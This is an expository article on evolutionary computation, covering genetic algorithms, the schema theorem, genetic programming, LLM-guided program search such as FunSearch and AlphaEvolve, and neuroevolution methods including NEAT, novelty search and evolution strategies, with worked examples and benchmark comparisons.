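# Evolutionary computation and neuroevolution: from genetic algorithms to evolved deep networks

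## How to run an evolutionary search over strings and programs

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, varies the better ones to make new candidates, and repeats the process. Engineers and researchers have used these methods to lay out circuits, schedule factory jobs, discover mathematical constructions and, under the name neuroevolution, set up artificial neural networks. Evolutionary search suits problems whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, especially when a bad score doesn't show what to change.

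John Holland and his students and colleagues at the University of Michigan developed the genetic algorithm (GA), the best-known form of evolutionary search, in the 1960s and 1970s. Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* presented a theory of the GA. During the same years, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed a related method, evolution strategies, in Germany.

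Most of today's AI is built by training neural networks with gradient descent rather than by evolution. A neural network is a large formula made of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a transformed total. Gradient descent trains the network by measuring its error on some examples, working out which way to change each weight to lower that error, and moving each weight a little that way. Backpropagation makes this efficient by finding the directions for all the weights in a single backward pass through the network. Reinforcement learning covers cases where there is no right answer to compare against, only a reward for the outcome (a game won, a robot still upright), and it usually relies on gradient descent too. Evolutionary search applies far more widely because it needs only a score for each candidate, not an error that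 changes smoothly with the weights. Where gradients exist, though, it is inefficient, because that score is a single number, while a gradient provides one for every weight.

### Holland's genetic algorithm

In *Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell (1995) illustrates the procedure with a robot that must get from an entrance to an exit in at most 100 moves. The user first chooses an encoding. Two bits can represent the four possible moves (forward, backward, left, right), so a candidate's 100 moves become a 200-bit string, called its genotype. The encoding matters because it determines which candidates are near neighbours. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a search that flips one bit at a time cannot step directly from one to the other.

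The next step is to define the fitness function. The computer runs the robot's moves and counts the steps that still separate it from the exit, and fewer steps mean higher fitness. A score of 1 for getting out and 0 otherwise would match the goal more closely, but it would be nearly useless because almost every random string would score 0 and selection would have no basis for choosing among them. Graded scores can cause a different problem, called deception. A robot can finish very close to the exit but on the wrong side of a wall, and a search that rewards this may never find the long way round.

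The computer then creates a population of random strings, scores them all and selects two parents to breed, favouring the fitter strings. Under fitness-proportional selection, Holland's scheme, a string with twice the average fitness becomes a parent twice as often as an average one. Stronger selection brings faster progress but reduces variety sooner. Proportional selection also depends on the scale of the scores. One string that scores far above the rest can dominate an early generation, while later, when every string scores between 100 and 101, selection barely favours the better ones. Many users prefer tournament selection, in which the computer draws a few strings at random and keeps the best as a parent. Drawing more strings makes selection stronger.

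With some probability, often around 0.7, the computer crosses the two parents by cutting both at the same random point and swapping the tails. Cutting 10000100 and 11111111 after the third bit yields 10011111 and 11100100. Crossover can combine good parts that arose in different strings, but it can just as easily split a good combination. Each bit of the offspring then mutates (flips) with a small probability, such as 0.001. If this probability is too low, a bit value that has vanished from the population may never come back, and if it is too high, the offspring keep little of what made their parents fit.

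Once there are as many offspring as parents, the offspring replace the parents. Many versions add elitism, which copies the best one or two strings unchanged into the next generation. This ensures that the best score never falls, but it also helps one family of strings take over the population. The run stops when a string reaches a target score, the budget of evaluations runs out, or many generations pass without improvement. Mitchell gives 50 to 500 or more generations as typical.

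Every user eventually encounters premature convergence. The average fitness rises almost to the best fitness, both level off well short of a good answer, and the population consists of near-copies of one string. Crossing near-copies produces more near-copies, so only mutation can still find anything new. The usual remedies are a larger population, weaker selection, more mutation, or several separate populations that rarely mix, and all of them tend to require more evaluations.

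Mitchell describes an experiment in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. He encoded each strategy as a string of 70 bits and measured its fitness by its average score against eight fixed opponents, which were representative of the 63 entries in an earlier tournament. With a population of 20 and 50 generations, each run tested about 1,000 of the 2^70 possible strategies. Even so, most of the strategies that evolved over 40 runs resembled tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move), which had won the tournament. Some scored substantially higher by exploiting weaknesses of those eight opponents. The algorithm selected only for scores against these opponents, so the scores don't show how well the strategies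 would do against others.

### The schema theorem

Holland used schemas to explain why this kind of search should beat blind trial and error. A schema is a template with wild cards. For example, `1****1` matches every six-bit string that begins and ends with 1. Its order is the number of fixed positions (here 2), and its defining length is the distance between the outermost fixed positions (here 5). Any string of length l matches 2^l schemas, so scoring one string yields a little evidence about all of them, an effect Holland named implicit parallelism.

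The schema theorem puts a floor under the number of strings that will match a given schema one generation later. For fitness-proportional selection and one-point crossover, it reads:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H)/f̄ × [1 − p_c δ(H)/(l − 1)] × (1 − p_m)^o(H)

H is the schema, m(H, t) is the number of strings in generation t that match it, and E[m(H, t+1)] is the expected number in the next generation. f(H) is the average fitness of the matching strings, and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. The term in square brackets is a lower bound on the probability that H survives crossover, where p_c is the probability that a pair of parents crosses over, δ(H) is the defining length of H, and l − 1 is the number of places where a string of length l can be cut. The last factor is the probability that mutation leaves H unchanged, where p_m is the probability that any one bit flips and o(H)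 is the order of H.

For example, suppose a schema has two fixed bits in strings of 10 bits, and its 20 copies have an average fitness 1.2 times the population's. Selection alone would raise the 20 copies to 24. With p_m = 0.01, mutation spares both fixed bits with probability 0.99² = 0.9801. If the two bits are adjacent, only one of the nine possible cuts separates them, so with p_c = 0.7 the schema survives crossover with probability at least 0.922, and the bound is about 21.7 copies. If they sit at opposite ends, every cut separates them, the minimum survival probability drops to 0.3, and the bound is about 7.1 copies. The expected number can be higher than this bound, because crossover leaves the schema intact when the partner carries the right bit. Still, the same fitness advantage guarantees growth in the first layout but not in the second, which is a good reason to place bits that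 work together side by side.

The theorem is correct, but it does not by itself explain a GA's power, as many people believed for years. That explanation also needs the building-block hypothesis, which holds that a GA works by finding short, fit, low-order schemas and joining them into longer, fitter ones. The theorem's inequality does not establish this, because it includes the schemas that crossover and mutation destroy but omits those that crossover assembles, and the hypothesis attributes the GA's power to that assembly. The inequality also covers only one generation. The popular claim that good schemas multiply exponentially assumes that f(H)/f̄ stays well above 1, but it cannot stay there for long, because the spreading copies of H raise f̄ towards f(H). The inequality also holds for every fitness function, even one that assigns scores at random, so it cannot distinguish the problems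 on which a GA does well from those on which it does badly. Mitchell points out that the basic growth term, f(H)/f̄, applies to any subset of strings, not just schemas.

### The Royal Road experiments

In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland proposed testing whether GAs really join building blocks by using artificial fitness functions with known features. The simplest, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits. Each block of all 1s earns 8 points and an incomplete block earns nothing, so the all-1s string scores 64. If the building-block hypothesis describes what GAs do, R1 should give them a "royal road", or easy path, to that string.

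*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest) compares a simple GA with hill climbers on R1, using 200 runs of each. The GA needed 61,334 evaluations on average to reach the best string. Random-mutation hill climbing, which keeps a single string, flips one random bit at a time and accepts the change unless the score drops, needed 6,179. Two stricter hill climbers failed to find the best string within 256,000 evaluations. *Fitness Landscapes* (Mitchell and Forrest) attributes the difference between the hill climbers to how they treat ties. Most single flips on R1 leave the score unchanged, so a climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck, while one that also accepts equal scores wanders across the plateau until it completes a block.

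The GA was slow largely because of an effect known as hitchhiking. Once a string completed a block, its descendants took over the population, carrying with them any 0s the string had elsewhere. Whole stretches of the string, especially those next to the completed block, then converged prematurely, and the search stalled there until mutation restored variation.

Mitchell and colleagues calculated the expected number of evaluations for the hill climber. Finding one eight-bit block takes about 301. Later blocks take longer because more and more flips are wasted on finished blocks, and the total for eight blocks comes to 6,549, close to the measured figure. They then analysed an idealised GA that draws a fresh random string every time, recognises any completed block and splices it at once into a saved string. With N blocks of K bits, the idealised GA needs on the order of 2^K log N evaluations,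 against 2^K N log N for the hill climber. On R1, the idealised GA needs roughly 700. It can't be run on a real problem because it has to know in advance which blocks matter, but it sets a limit on what crossover could achieve on such a function.

Several conditions for a real GA to beat the hill climber follow from this analysis. The population must be large enough, selection slow enough and mutation frequent enough that no position settles on one value. But selection must also be strong enough to preserve good blocks, crossover must combine blocks faster than the search discovers them, and the string must contain enough blocks for the factor of N to matter. These conditions conflict, most obviously over the mutation rate. On R4, a 128-bit function that rewards each new level of assembly by only a small step, a GA with a population of 500 reached the third of four levels about twice as often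 as the hill climber, and much faster. Neither reached the fourth within a million evaluations. *When A Genetic Algorithm Outperforms Hill-Climbing* (Prügel-Bennett, 2004) later introduced another toy problem, an upward slope interrupted by hurdles, on which a GA with crossover beat both the hill climbers and a GA without crossover.

All of these are toy functions, and R1 results for one simple GA don't discredit the whole family. But they do mean that anyone who reports success with a GA should compare it with a hill climber on the same budget. Much of the early enthusiasm for GAs was not backed by such a comparison.

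### Koza's genetic programming

Fixed-length bit strings are poorly suited to representing computer programs. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, set out the standard alternative in his 1992 book *Genetic Programming*, which keeps the genetic algorithm but makes each genotype a program in the form of a tree. The user supplies a function set, the operations allowed at the branching points (arithmetic, comparisons, if-then), and a terminal set, the inputs and constants allowed at the leaves. Every function must accept any value another function might return, so Koza's division returned 1 whenever the divisor was 0. Fitness comes from running the program on test cases. Subtree crossover picks a random point in each parent and swaps the subtrees rooted there. The offspring always run because any subtree is legal anywhere.

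For example, symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits given data. Suppose the hidden formula is x² + x + 1 and the data are its values at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The functions are + and ×, the terminals are x and 1, and a program's error is the sum of the absolute differences between its outputs and the data. Parent A is (x × x) + 1, with an error of 6. Parent B is (x + 1) + (x + 1), with an error of 9. Suppose crossover swaps the leaf 1 in A with one of the (x + 1) branches in B. One child is (x × x) + (x + 1), which matches the hidden formula, and the other is 1 + (x + 1), with an error of 7.

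In real runs, programs tend to grow without a matching gain in fitness, a problem called bloat. For instance, a branch multiplied by zero can grow indefinitely without changing the output. This padding gives a program an advantage, because a crossover inside it does no damage, so the program's offspring are more likely to keep its fitness. To limit bloat, Koza capped the depth of the trees, and others subtract a small penalty for length from the fitness score.

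In the 2003 book *Genetic Programming IV*, Koza, Martin Keane and others counted 36 results of genetic programming as competitive with human work, on criteria such as matching a patented invention. Of these, 21 duplicated or infringed existing patents, and two were new inventions that the team considered patentable. The results were working designs for circuits, controllers and other things, and it is impressive that a blind search reached them. But people had chosen the parts list, the simulator and the score, and most of the patent cases were rediscoveries of things engineers already knew how to build.

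### Language models as the source of variation

Koza's operators cut and splice code without regard to what it does, and most random edits to a working program break it. Users could design better edits by hand, but only for one problem at a time. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model to make the edits instead. In their system, FunSearch, built at Google DeepMind, the user writes a program skeleton with one piece missing and a function that scores solutions. The computer draws two earlier versions of that piece from the population, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them into a prompt in order of score, followed by the header of a third version with no body. The model writes the body, and the computer runs the result, discards it if it fails and otherwise stores it with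 its score. Several separate populations, or islands, evolve in parallel. To counter premature convergence, every four hours the system wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving island.

FunSearch's main result is a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A cap set here is a set of vectors, each a list of eight entries from 0, 1 and 2, in which no three sum to zero modulo 3. FunSearch evolved a rule that ranks the vectors, and a fixed greedy procedure added them in that order whenever the condition allowed. Only four of 140 runs found a set of 512, and the results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model used little of the problem's context and served mainly as a source of varied, grammatical programs with an occasional good idea.

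*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, relies more on the language model. It evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, using larger Gemini models that also receive instructions, background material and the results of earlier tests. It needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch used millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Results on this kind of problem were clearly worse when the model saw only the original program every time, with no evolving population, so the evolutionary loop contributed something beyond repeated sampling.

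Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the matrix result matters much. The method uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes three real multiplications, so the saving disappears for matrices of real numbers. Mathematicians have since answered that objection with a 48-multiplication variant that needs no complex coefficients, but the improvement is still small. Applied recursively to large matrices, the method takes time proportional to about n^2.79, against n^2.81 for Strassen's, while theorists already know (wholly impractical) methods near n^2.37. Davis also complains that of more than 50 mathematical problems, the team published only the 13 or so on which AlphaEvolve beat the record, and did not describe the human effort behind them. The engineering results are easier to appreciate. Measurements after deployment show that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve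 found recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

Much of the later mathematical work evolves programs that search for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this approach, called *search mode*, in which one compute-intensive call to the language model produces a program that can try many solutions using little compute. Others have adopted the approach through OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), for example, uses it to pack as many 1s as possible into a matrix without creating a forbidden pattern.

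The newest systems give the model more to do between evaluations. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model agent in charge of each island and lets it write and run its own experiments before it submits a program. Peng and colleagues compared this with the same system without the experiments, and with OpenEvolve, on two scheduling and packing tasks, using three inexpensive models and five runs of each method per model. The experimenting agents produced the best average programs with every model and needed far fewer official evaluations, but whether they also saved money depended on the model and the budget. On twelve equation-discovery problems, they recovered more of the true formulas than PySR, a modern descendant of Koza's method. Some rival systems that Peng and colleagues survey drop the outer evolutionary loop and let a single agent decide what to try next,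 so it is an open question how much of Holland's method a strong enough model still needs.

All of these systems need an automatic scorer. Novikov and colleagues rule out tasks that require experiments by hand. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should measure degrees of success. In 2023 they set aside theorem proving because it was unclear how to grade a failed attempt. The scorer must also be hard for the search to exploit. When a program crashes in AgenticEvolve, the agent receives only the type and location of the error, because a longer message could leak statistics of the hidden test data.

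## How to evolve the weights and wiring of a neural network

Neuroevolution applies selection, crossover and mutation to neural networks. The user first decides what a genotype holds: all the weights of a network with fixed wiring, one neuron, one weight, or the wiring together with the weights. Researchers began with the simplest option, a list of all the weights, and many later designs work around the problems it causes for crossover.

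### All the weights in one list

Montana and Davis (1989), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, evolved a network to sort lofargrams, which are pictures of underwater sound, into interesting and uninteresting ones. The network had four inputs, one output, and two hidden layers between them, with seven and ten units. Each unit fed every unit in the next layer, giving 108 connections. A genotype was a list of 126 real numbers, one for each connection's weight and one for the adjustable threshold of each of the 18 non-input units. Networks with lower total squared error on 236 training examples, already classified by experts, had higher fitness.

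Mitchell (1998) explains in *Evolving Neural Networks* that Montana and Davis designed their mutation and crossover operators around the units of the network. Mutation picks a few non-input units and adds a random number between −1 and 1 to every weight leading into them. Crossover builds a child one unit at a time, choosing a parent at random for each unit and copying all of that unit's incoming weights from that parent. Copying these weights as a group makes sense because the unit's response depends on their combination.

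Montana and Davis ran the GA for 200 generations with a population of 50, or 10,000 evaluations, and backpropagation for 5,000 passes through the training data. They counted two evaluations as one pass, because an evaluation only runs the network forwards, while backpropagation also needs a backward step, which takes more computation. By that count, the GA reached lower errors sooner.

This was a win over plain backpropagation only. Schaffer, Whitley and Eshelman noted in a 1992 survey, cited by Mitchell, that GAs had not beaten the best gradient methods of the time on tasks with known right answers. The comparison with backpropagation also used training error, which doesn't show how well a network handles new examples. Cantú-Paz and Kamath criticize many comparisons in the field for the same fault in *An Empirical Comparison of Combinations of Evolutionary Algorithms and Neural Networks*.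 They tested eight ways of combining evolution with neural networks on 15 datasets, and most were no more accurate than hand-designed networks trained with simple backpropagation.

There is little reason to evolve the weights when every example comes with a right answer. Schaffer and colleagues expected genetic algorithms to be most useful on other tasks, such as reinforcement learning, and the inventors of the later methods tested them mainly on control tasks of that kind.

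### Competing conventions

When a genotype is a list of weights, many genotypes can encode the same network, a flaw that bit strings for a robot's moves do not have. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, does not change the function the network computes. A layer of three hidden units can therefore be written as 6 different genotypes, and a layer of ten as 3,628,800.

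Suppose a good network needs three hidden units that do jobs A, B and C. One parent lists them as [A,B,C] and the other as [C,B,A]. The parents behave identically, but crossing them after the second unit produces two broken children: [A,B,A], which lacks C, and [C,B,C], which lacks A. Researchers call this the competing-conventions problem. Montana and Davis's crossover keeps each unit whole but doesn't prevent the problem, because it matches units by position, and units in the same position may do different jobs.

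The damage lessens once the population settles on one order, but until then crossover often amounts to a large random mutation. According to *Training of Neural Networks by means of Genetic Algorithms*, Whitley claimed in 1991 that the problem would keep GAs from effectively training networks whose weights took up more than 300 bits. At eight bits per weight, that is fewer than 40 weights. Montana and Davis had already trained a network with 126 weights, though they encoded the weights as real numbers and used special operators. Other researchers gave up crossover and relied on mutation.

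### One neuron or one weight at a time

Enforced SubPopulations (ESP), which Faustino Gomez and Risto Miikkulainen developed in the 1990s, encodes a single neuron in each genotype. The user fixes the number of hidden units, and the algorithm keeps a separate subpopulation for each one. To test the neurons, it draws one from every subpopulation, assembles them into a network, runs the network on the task and credits the score to each neuron in it. After many trials, a neuron's fitness is the average score of the networks that included it. Neurons breed only within their own subpopulation.

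This arrangement pushes the population towards one convention. Suppose the first subpopulation starts with some neurons that do job A and others that do job C. If the other subpopulations mostly supply B and C, a neuron that does A helps its networks more than a second C would, so the A neurons leave more offspring. An earlier method, SANE, evolved separate blueprints that recorded which neurons to combine, but it kept all the neurons in one population, so neurons with quite different jobs could mate. ESP prevents this.

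Gomez, Schmidhuber and Miikkulainen (2008) extended cooperative coevolution to single weights in *Accelerated Neural Evolution through Cooperatively Coevolved Synapses*. Their method, CoSyNE, stores the population as a table with one row for each connection in a network with fixed wiring and one column for each candidate network. It scores every column, breeds the best quarter by crossover and mutation, and replaces the least fit weights in each row with the children's weights. It then shuffles the remaining weights within each row, so most weights belong to a different network in the next generation.

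The shuffling counters hitchhiking, which slowed the GA on the Royal Road functions, and it also makes a useful weight less likely to disappear along with a bad network. When Gomez and colleagues ran the same starting population with its genotypes divided into 1, 8 or 64 separately evolving parts, the population converged more slowly with more parts, which left it more time to explore. But the shuffling also breaks up good combinations of weights, which Gomez and colleagues warn could become a problem for large networks.

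### NEAT: evolving the wiring as well

ESP and CoSyNE leave the user to choose the wiring, usually by trial and error. The simplest way to evolve it is to give the genotype one bit for every possible connection. Mitchell describes a 1989 project by Miller, Todd and Hegde that did this and used backpropagation to set the weights. It succeeded on toy problems, but the number of bits grows with the square of the number of units. Crossover also becomes harder, because two parents may have different numbers of units and no obvious correspondence between their layouts.

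Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, solved the matching problem by keeping track of where each gene came from. Their method, NEAT, lists a network's connections as genes. Each gene records the two units it connects, the weight, whether the connection is on or off, and a historical marker, a serial number assigned when the gene first appeared. Two genes with the same marker descend from the same mutation, or from mutations that added the same connection in the same generation, so they describe the same connection even if their weights now differ.

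Besides changing weights, mutation can add structure, either by connecting two unconnected units with a random weight or by splitting an existing connection with a new unit. Splitting disables the old connection, gives the connection into the new unit a weight of 1, and gives the connection out of it the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only a little at first.

For example, take two networks, P and Q, with inputs 1 and 2 and output 3. Both inherited a mutation that split the connection from 2 to 3 by inserting unit 4. P's ancestors later gained a connection from 1 to 4, while Q's ancestors split the connection from 1 to 3 by inserting unit 5. Lined up by marker, their genes look like this:

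| Marker | Connection | Weight in P | Weight in Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 (off) |
| 2 | 2 → 3 | −0.5 (off) | −0.3 (off) |
| 3 | 2 → 4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 4 → 3 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 1 → 4 | 0.4 | no gene |
| 6 | 1 → 5 | no gene | 1.0 |
| 7 | 5 → 3 | no gene | 0.3 |

In crossover, the child takes each matching gene (1 to 4 here) from either parent at random and all the unmatched genes from the fitter parent, so the computer never has to analyse what the networks do. If Q is fitter, the child gets genes 6 and 7 but not gene 5.

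The markers also provide a measure of how far apart two networks are:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W̄

E is the number of excess genes, those with markers beyond the end of the other parent's list. D is the number of disjoint genes, which are unmatched but fall within the other parent's range. W̄ is the average difference in weight between matching genes, including any that are off, and N is the number of genes in the larger genotype. The coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ set how much each part counts. In the example, genes 6 and 7 are excess and gene 5 is disjoint. The weights of the four matching genes differ by 0.4, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, so W̄ is 0.5. Stanley and Miikkulainen allow N to be 1 when both genotypes have fewer than 20 genes, and in most of their experiments the coefficients were 1, 1 and 0.4. That makes δ = 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2, just above their threshold of 3.0, so P and Q belong to different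 species. (With N = 20, three unmatched genes would add only 0.15.)

NEAT needs species because new structure usually lowers fitness at first. A new connection starts with an untested weight, and in open competition the network would probably die out before evolution could tune that weight. So NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, then allots offspring to each species in proportion to its members' total adjusted fitness. A species of five networks therefore gets as many offspring as a species of 100 with the same average fitness. Large species can't easily take over, and a new design has some generations to improve while competing with similar networks. Species that have not improved for 15 generations stop breeding.

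NEAT starts every run with networks that have no hidden units, so the search begins with few weights, and added weights persist only if their networks do well. Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT 100 times on XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Networks without hidden units can't compute XOR, but one hidden unit is enough. NEAT found a solution every time, with an average of 2.35 hidden units.

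### Double pole balancing

The usual test for these methods was a simulated cart with two upright poles on hinges, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds and must keep both poles up, without leaving a 4.8-metre track, for 100,000 steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, the network receives the positions and velocities of the cart and poles. In the harder version, it receives only the positions, so it needs feedback connections to estimate the velocities. A network can keep the poles up without estimating velocities by shaking the cart rapidly back and forth, so researchers often use a fitness function that penalises this movement.

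The table gives the average number of networks each method tested before it found a solution. All the figures for the harder version use the fitness function that penalises shaking.

| Method | What evolves | Easier version | Harder version, Stanley and Miikkulainen | Harder version, Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | nothing | 474,329 | | 1,232,296 |
| Conventional neuroevolution | all weights in one list | 22,100 | | 87,623 |
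| SANE | neurons and blueprints | 12,600 | | 451,612 |
| ESP | one neuron per genotype | 3,800 | 169,466 | 26,342 |
| NEAT | weights and wiring | 3,600 | 33,184 | 6,929 |
| CMA-ES | all weights in one list | 895 | | 6,061 |
| CoSyNE | one weight per genotype | 954 | | 3,416 |

The last two columns come from different tests. Stanley and Miikkulainen started the long pole 1 degree from vertical and also required a solution to balance the poles briefly from at least 200 of 625 other starting positions. Gomez and colleagues started it at 4 degrees in their own runs and dropped the extra requirement. They took NEAT's figure from Stanley's later dissertation, which used populations of 16 instead of 1,000. NEAT leads ESP by similar ratios in the two columns, about five to one and four to one.

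Stanley and Miikkulainen presented that lead as evidence that evolving the wiring helps. But ESP had to restart about four times per solution on the harder version, while NEAT never did, and without counting restarts the two methods were about equally fast. Two methods with fixed wiring later beat NEAT. One of them, CMA-ES, is an evolution strategy that samples new candidates around a single point and learns which directions of change work best. It doesn't combine two distant parents, so competing conventions hardly affect it. The other, CoSyNE, used networks with one hidden unit, so there were no hidden units to put in a different order. The user had chosen that small size in advance, whereas NEAT had to find that a small network was enough. The benchmark therefore supports NEAT as a way to avoid guessing the network's size, but it doesn't show that evolving the wiring works better than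 fixing it at a well-chosen size.

Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT one at a time and ran each reduced version on the easier task. Full NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations. Without crossover it needed 5,557, so the markers made crossover useful, but only modestly. Starting from random wiring raised the figure to 23,033, and 5% of runs failed. The version without growth, which had ten hidden units from the start, failed in 80% of runs and averaged 30,239 evaluations in the rest.

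Without species, a version of NEAT that started small would have stayed small, because no new structure could survive. Stanley and Miikkulainen therefore started the version without species from random wiring too, and it needed 25,600 evaluations and failed in 25% of runs. Because of that change, the fair comparison is with the random-wiring version above, not with full NEAT. Compared with that version, species made the search much more reliable but only slightly faster when it succeeded. Starting small seems to have mattered most for speed.

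These results all come from networks with only a few units. One of NEAT's solutions to the harder version used a single hidden unit with a connection to itself, which detected whether the poles were falling towards or away from each other. Balancing one pole is so easy that random guessing took 199 evaluations on average, against 743 for NEAT, and Gomez and colleagues hoped their results would end its use as a test. Balancing two poles is hard enough to reveal differences between the methods, and between the methods and guessing. The reinforcement learning methods of the time that learn the value of each action made no noticeable progress on the harder version in about 12 hours of computation. But a ranking on networks with a few dozen weights is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on networks with millions, where NEAT's one gene per connection becomes unwieldy. HyperNEAT, introduced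 in the late 2000s, shortens the genotype by using NEAT to evolve a small network that takes the positions of any two units in a larger network and outputs the weight between them.

### Deception and novelty search

Stanley and Miikkulainen suggested that NEAT would suit deceptive problems, because a population stuck at a poor solution can escape by adding connections. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described a case where adding connections was not enough. They used NEAT to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze whose dead ends come close to the goal. Fitness depended on the robot's final straight-line distance from the goal, so robots scored better in those dead ends than on the early part of the correct route.

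Lehman and Stanley replaced fitness with novelty. They scored each robot by the average distance from where it finished to the nearest finishing points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. Robots that end up somewhere unusual leave the most offspring, and distance to the goal plays no part in selection. Once many robots have hit the walls near the start, only those that get further count as novel, so the population gradually spreads through the maze.

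On the harder of two mazes, NEAT with novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. NEAT with the ordinary fitness function reached it in 3 runs and NEAT with random selection in 4, so selecting for fitness worked no better than selecting at random.

Novelty search still depends on a well-chosen description of behaviour. In a closed maze, a robot can finish in a limited number of places, one of which is the goal. When Lehman and Stanley left a gap in the outer wall, robots could keep finishing in new places in the empty space outside, and novelty search succeeded in only about one run in twenty. It also finds a solution only if one of the new behaviours is what the user wants, which becomes less likely as the range of possible behaviours grows.

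*Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) repeated the maze experiment on a much larger scale. The robot's controller now received an image of the maze from above instead of a few sensor readings, and the network had over 4 million weights. A simple GA that selected for novelty solved the maze. The same GA selecting for reward got stuck in the trap, as did evolution strategies and two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, DQN and A2C. None of the methods that failed had an added exploration method, such as the bonuses for reaching unfamiliar situations that reinforcement learning researchers had already developed. The result is therefore good evidence that pursuing reward alone fails in such a maze and that a GA can search millions of weights, but it is not a fair comparison of evolution and gradient descent.

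## How to evolve a deep network, and how the results compare with gradient descent

In 2017 two industrial laboratories showed that evolution could train networks of the size deep learning researchers were then using. OpenAI used evolution strategies (ES), and Uber AI Labs used a simple genetic algorithm. Both kept the architecture fixed and evolved a list of all the weights, as Montana and Davis had done.

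### Evolution strategies

The method in Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a single list of weights, θ. At each step the computer draws N random perturbations, ε₁ to ε_N. Each is a list as long as θ, with entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The computer multiplies each perturbation by a small noise scale σ, adds it to θ, runs the resulting network on the task and records its reward R_n. It then discards the perturbed networks and updates θ:

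θ ← θ + α × (1/(Nσ)) × Σ R_n ε_n

Here α sets the step size. For example, a network with two weights might be trained with σ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and two perturbations, (1, 0.5) and its mirror image (−1, −0.5). If their rewards are 12 and 8, the weighted sum is (4, 2) and θ moves by (0.2, 0.1), towards the perturbation with the higher reward. If both rewards are 10, the terms cancel and θ does not change.

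With many perturbations, this update approximates a gradient. Close to θ, a perturbed network's reward is roughly R(θ) + σ g·ε, where g is the gradient of the reward. The R(θ) term is the same for every perturbation, so it averages out. This leaves the average of (g·ε)ε, which converges to g because the entries of ε are independent and have variance 1. More precisely, ES follows the gradient of the average reward over perturbed networks around θ. That average changes smoothly even where the reward itself jumps, so ES needs no derivative of the reward.

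ES is also easy to run in parallel on many machines. If every machine has the random seeds the others use, each can regenerate all the perturbations, so the machines only have to exchange rewards. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

### Uber AI's deep genetic algorithm

Such and colleagues, who ran the pixel-maze experiment, kept a real population. Their Atari runs started with 1,000 random networks. In each generation, they scored every network and kept the top 20 as parents. Each child was a copy of a randomly chosen parent with normally distributed noise, at a scale of 0.002, added to all its weights. They did not use crossover. They also carried one elite network into the next generation unchanged. Because Atari scores depend partly on luck, they tested each of the ten best networks another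 30 times before choosing the elite.

A large population of networks with millions of weights each is awkward to store and send between machines. But a child differs from its parent only by random noise, which can be reproduced from its seed. Each network was therefore stored as a list of seeds, one for the initial weights and one for each mutation since. The list grows with the number of generations, not the size of the network, and the final Atari networks took up 8,000 to 50,000 times less space than their weights would have. This method can't compress a network trained another way.

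The deep GA uses the same kind of noise as ES but does not estimate a gradient from it. It keeps or discards each child whole, and the 980 or so networks outside the top 20 contribute nothing, whereas in ES a low-scoring perturbation moves θ in the opposite direction. The GA can jump over a dip in the reward, and it needs only one exceptional child to make progress. ES advances only if the average reward of its perturbed networks improves, which may be why it usually got stuck at a narrow corridor in the pixel maze, while the GA got through.

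### The price of a gradient estimated from scores

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, analysed how much of an ES step points the right way when the reward is a linear function of the weights. They used a common variant that rescales the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and absorbs 1/σ into α. The expected movement along the gradient is then α, however many perturbations there are. The update also moves sideways at random, by a typical distance of α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights. So the squared cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is about

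α² / (α² + α²(d − 1)/N) ≈ N/(N + d)

For 30 perturbations of 7 billion weights, this is 4 × 10⁻⁹. To raise it to one half, ES would need about 7 billion perturbations, each with its own forward pass. Backpropagation computes every derivative with roughly as much computation as three forward passes.

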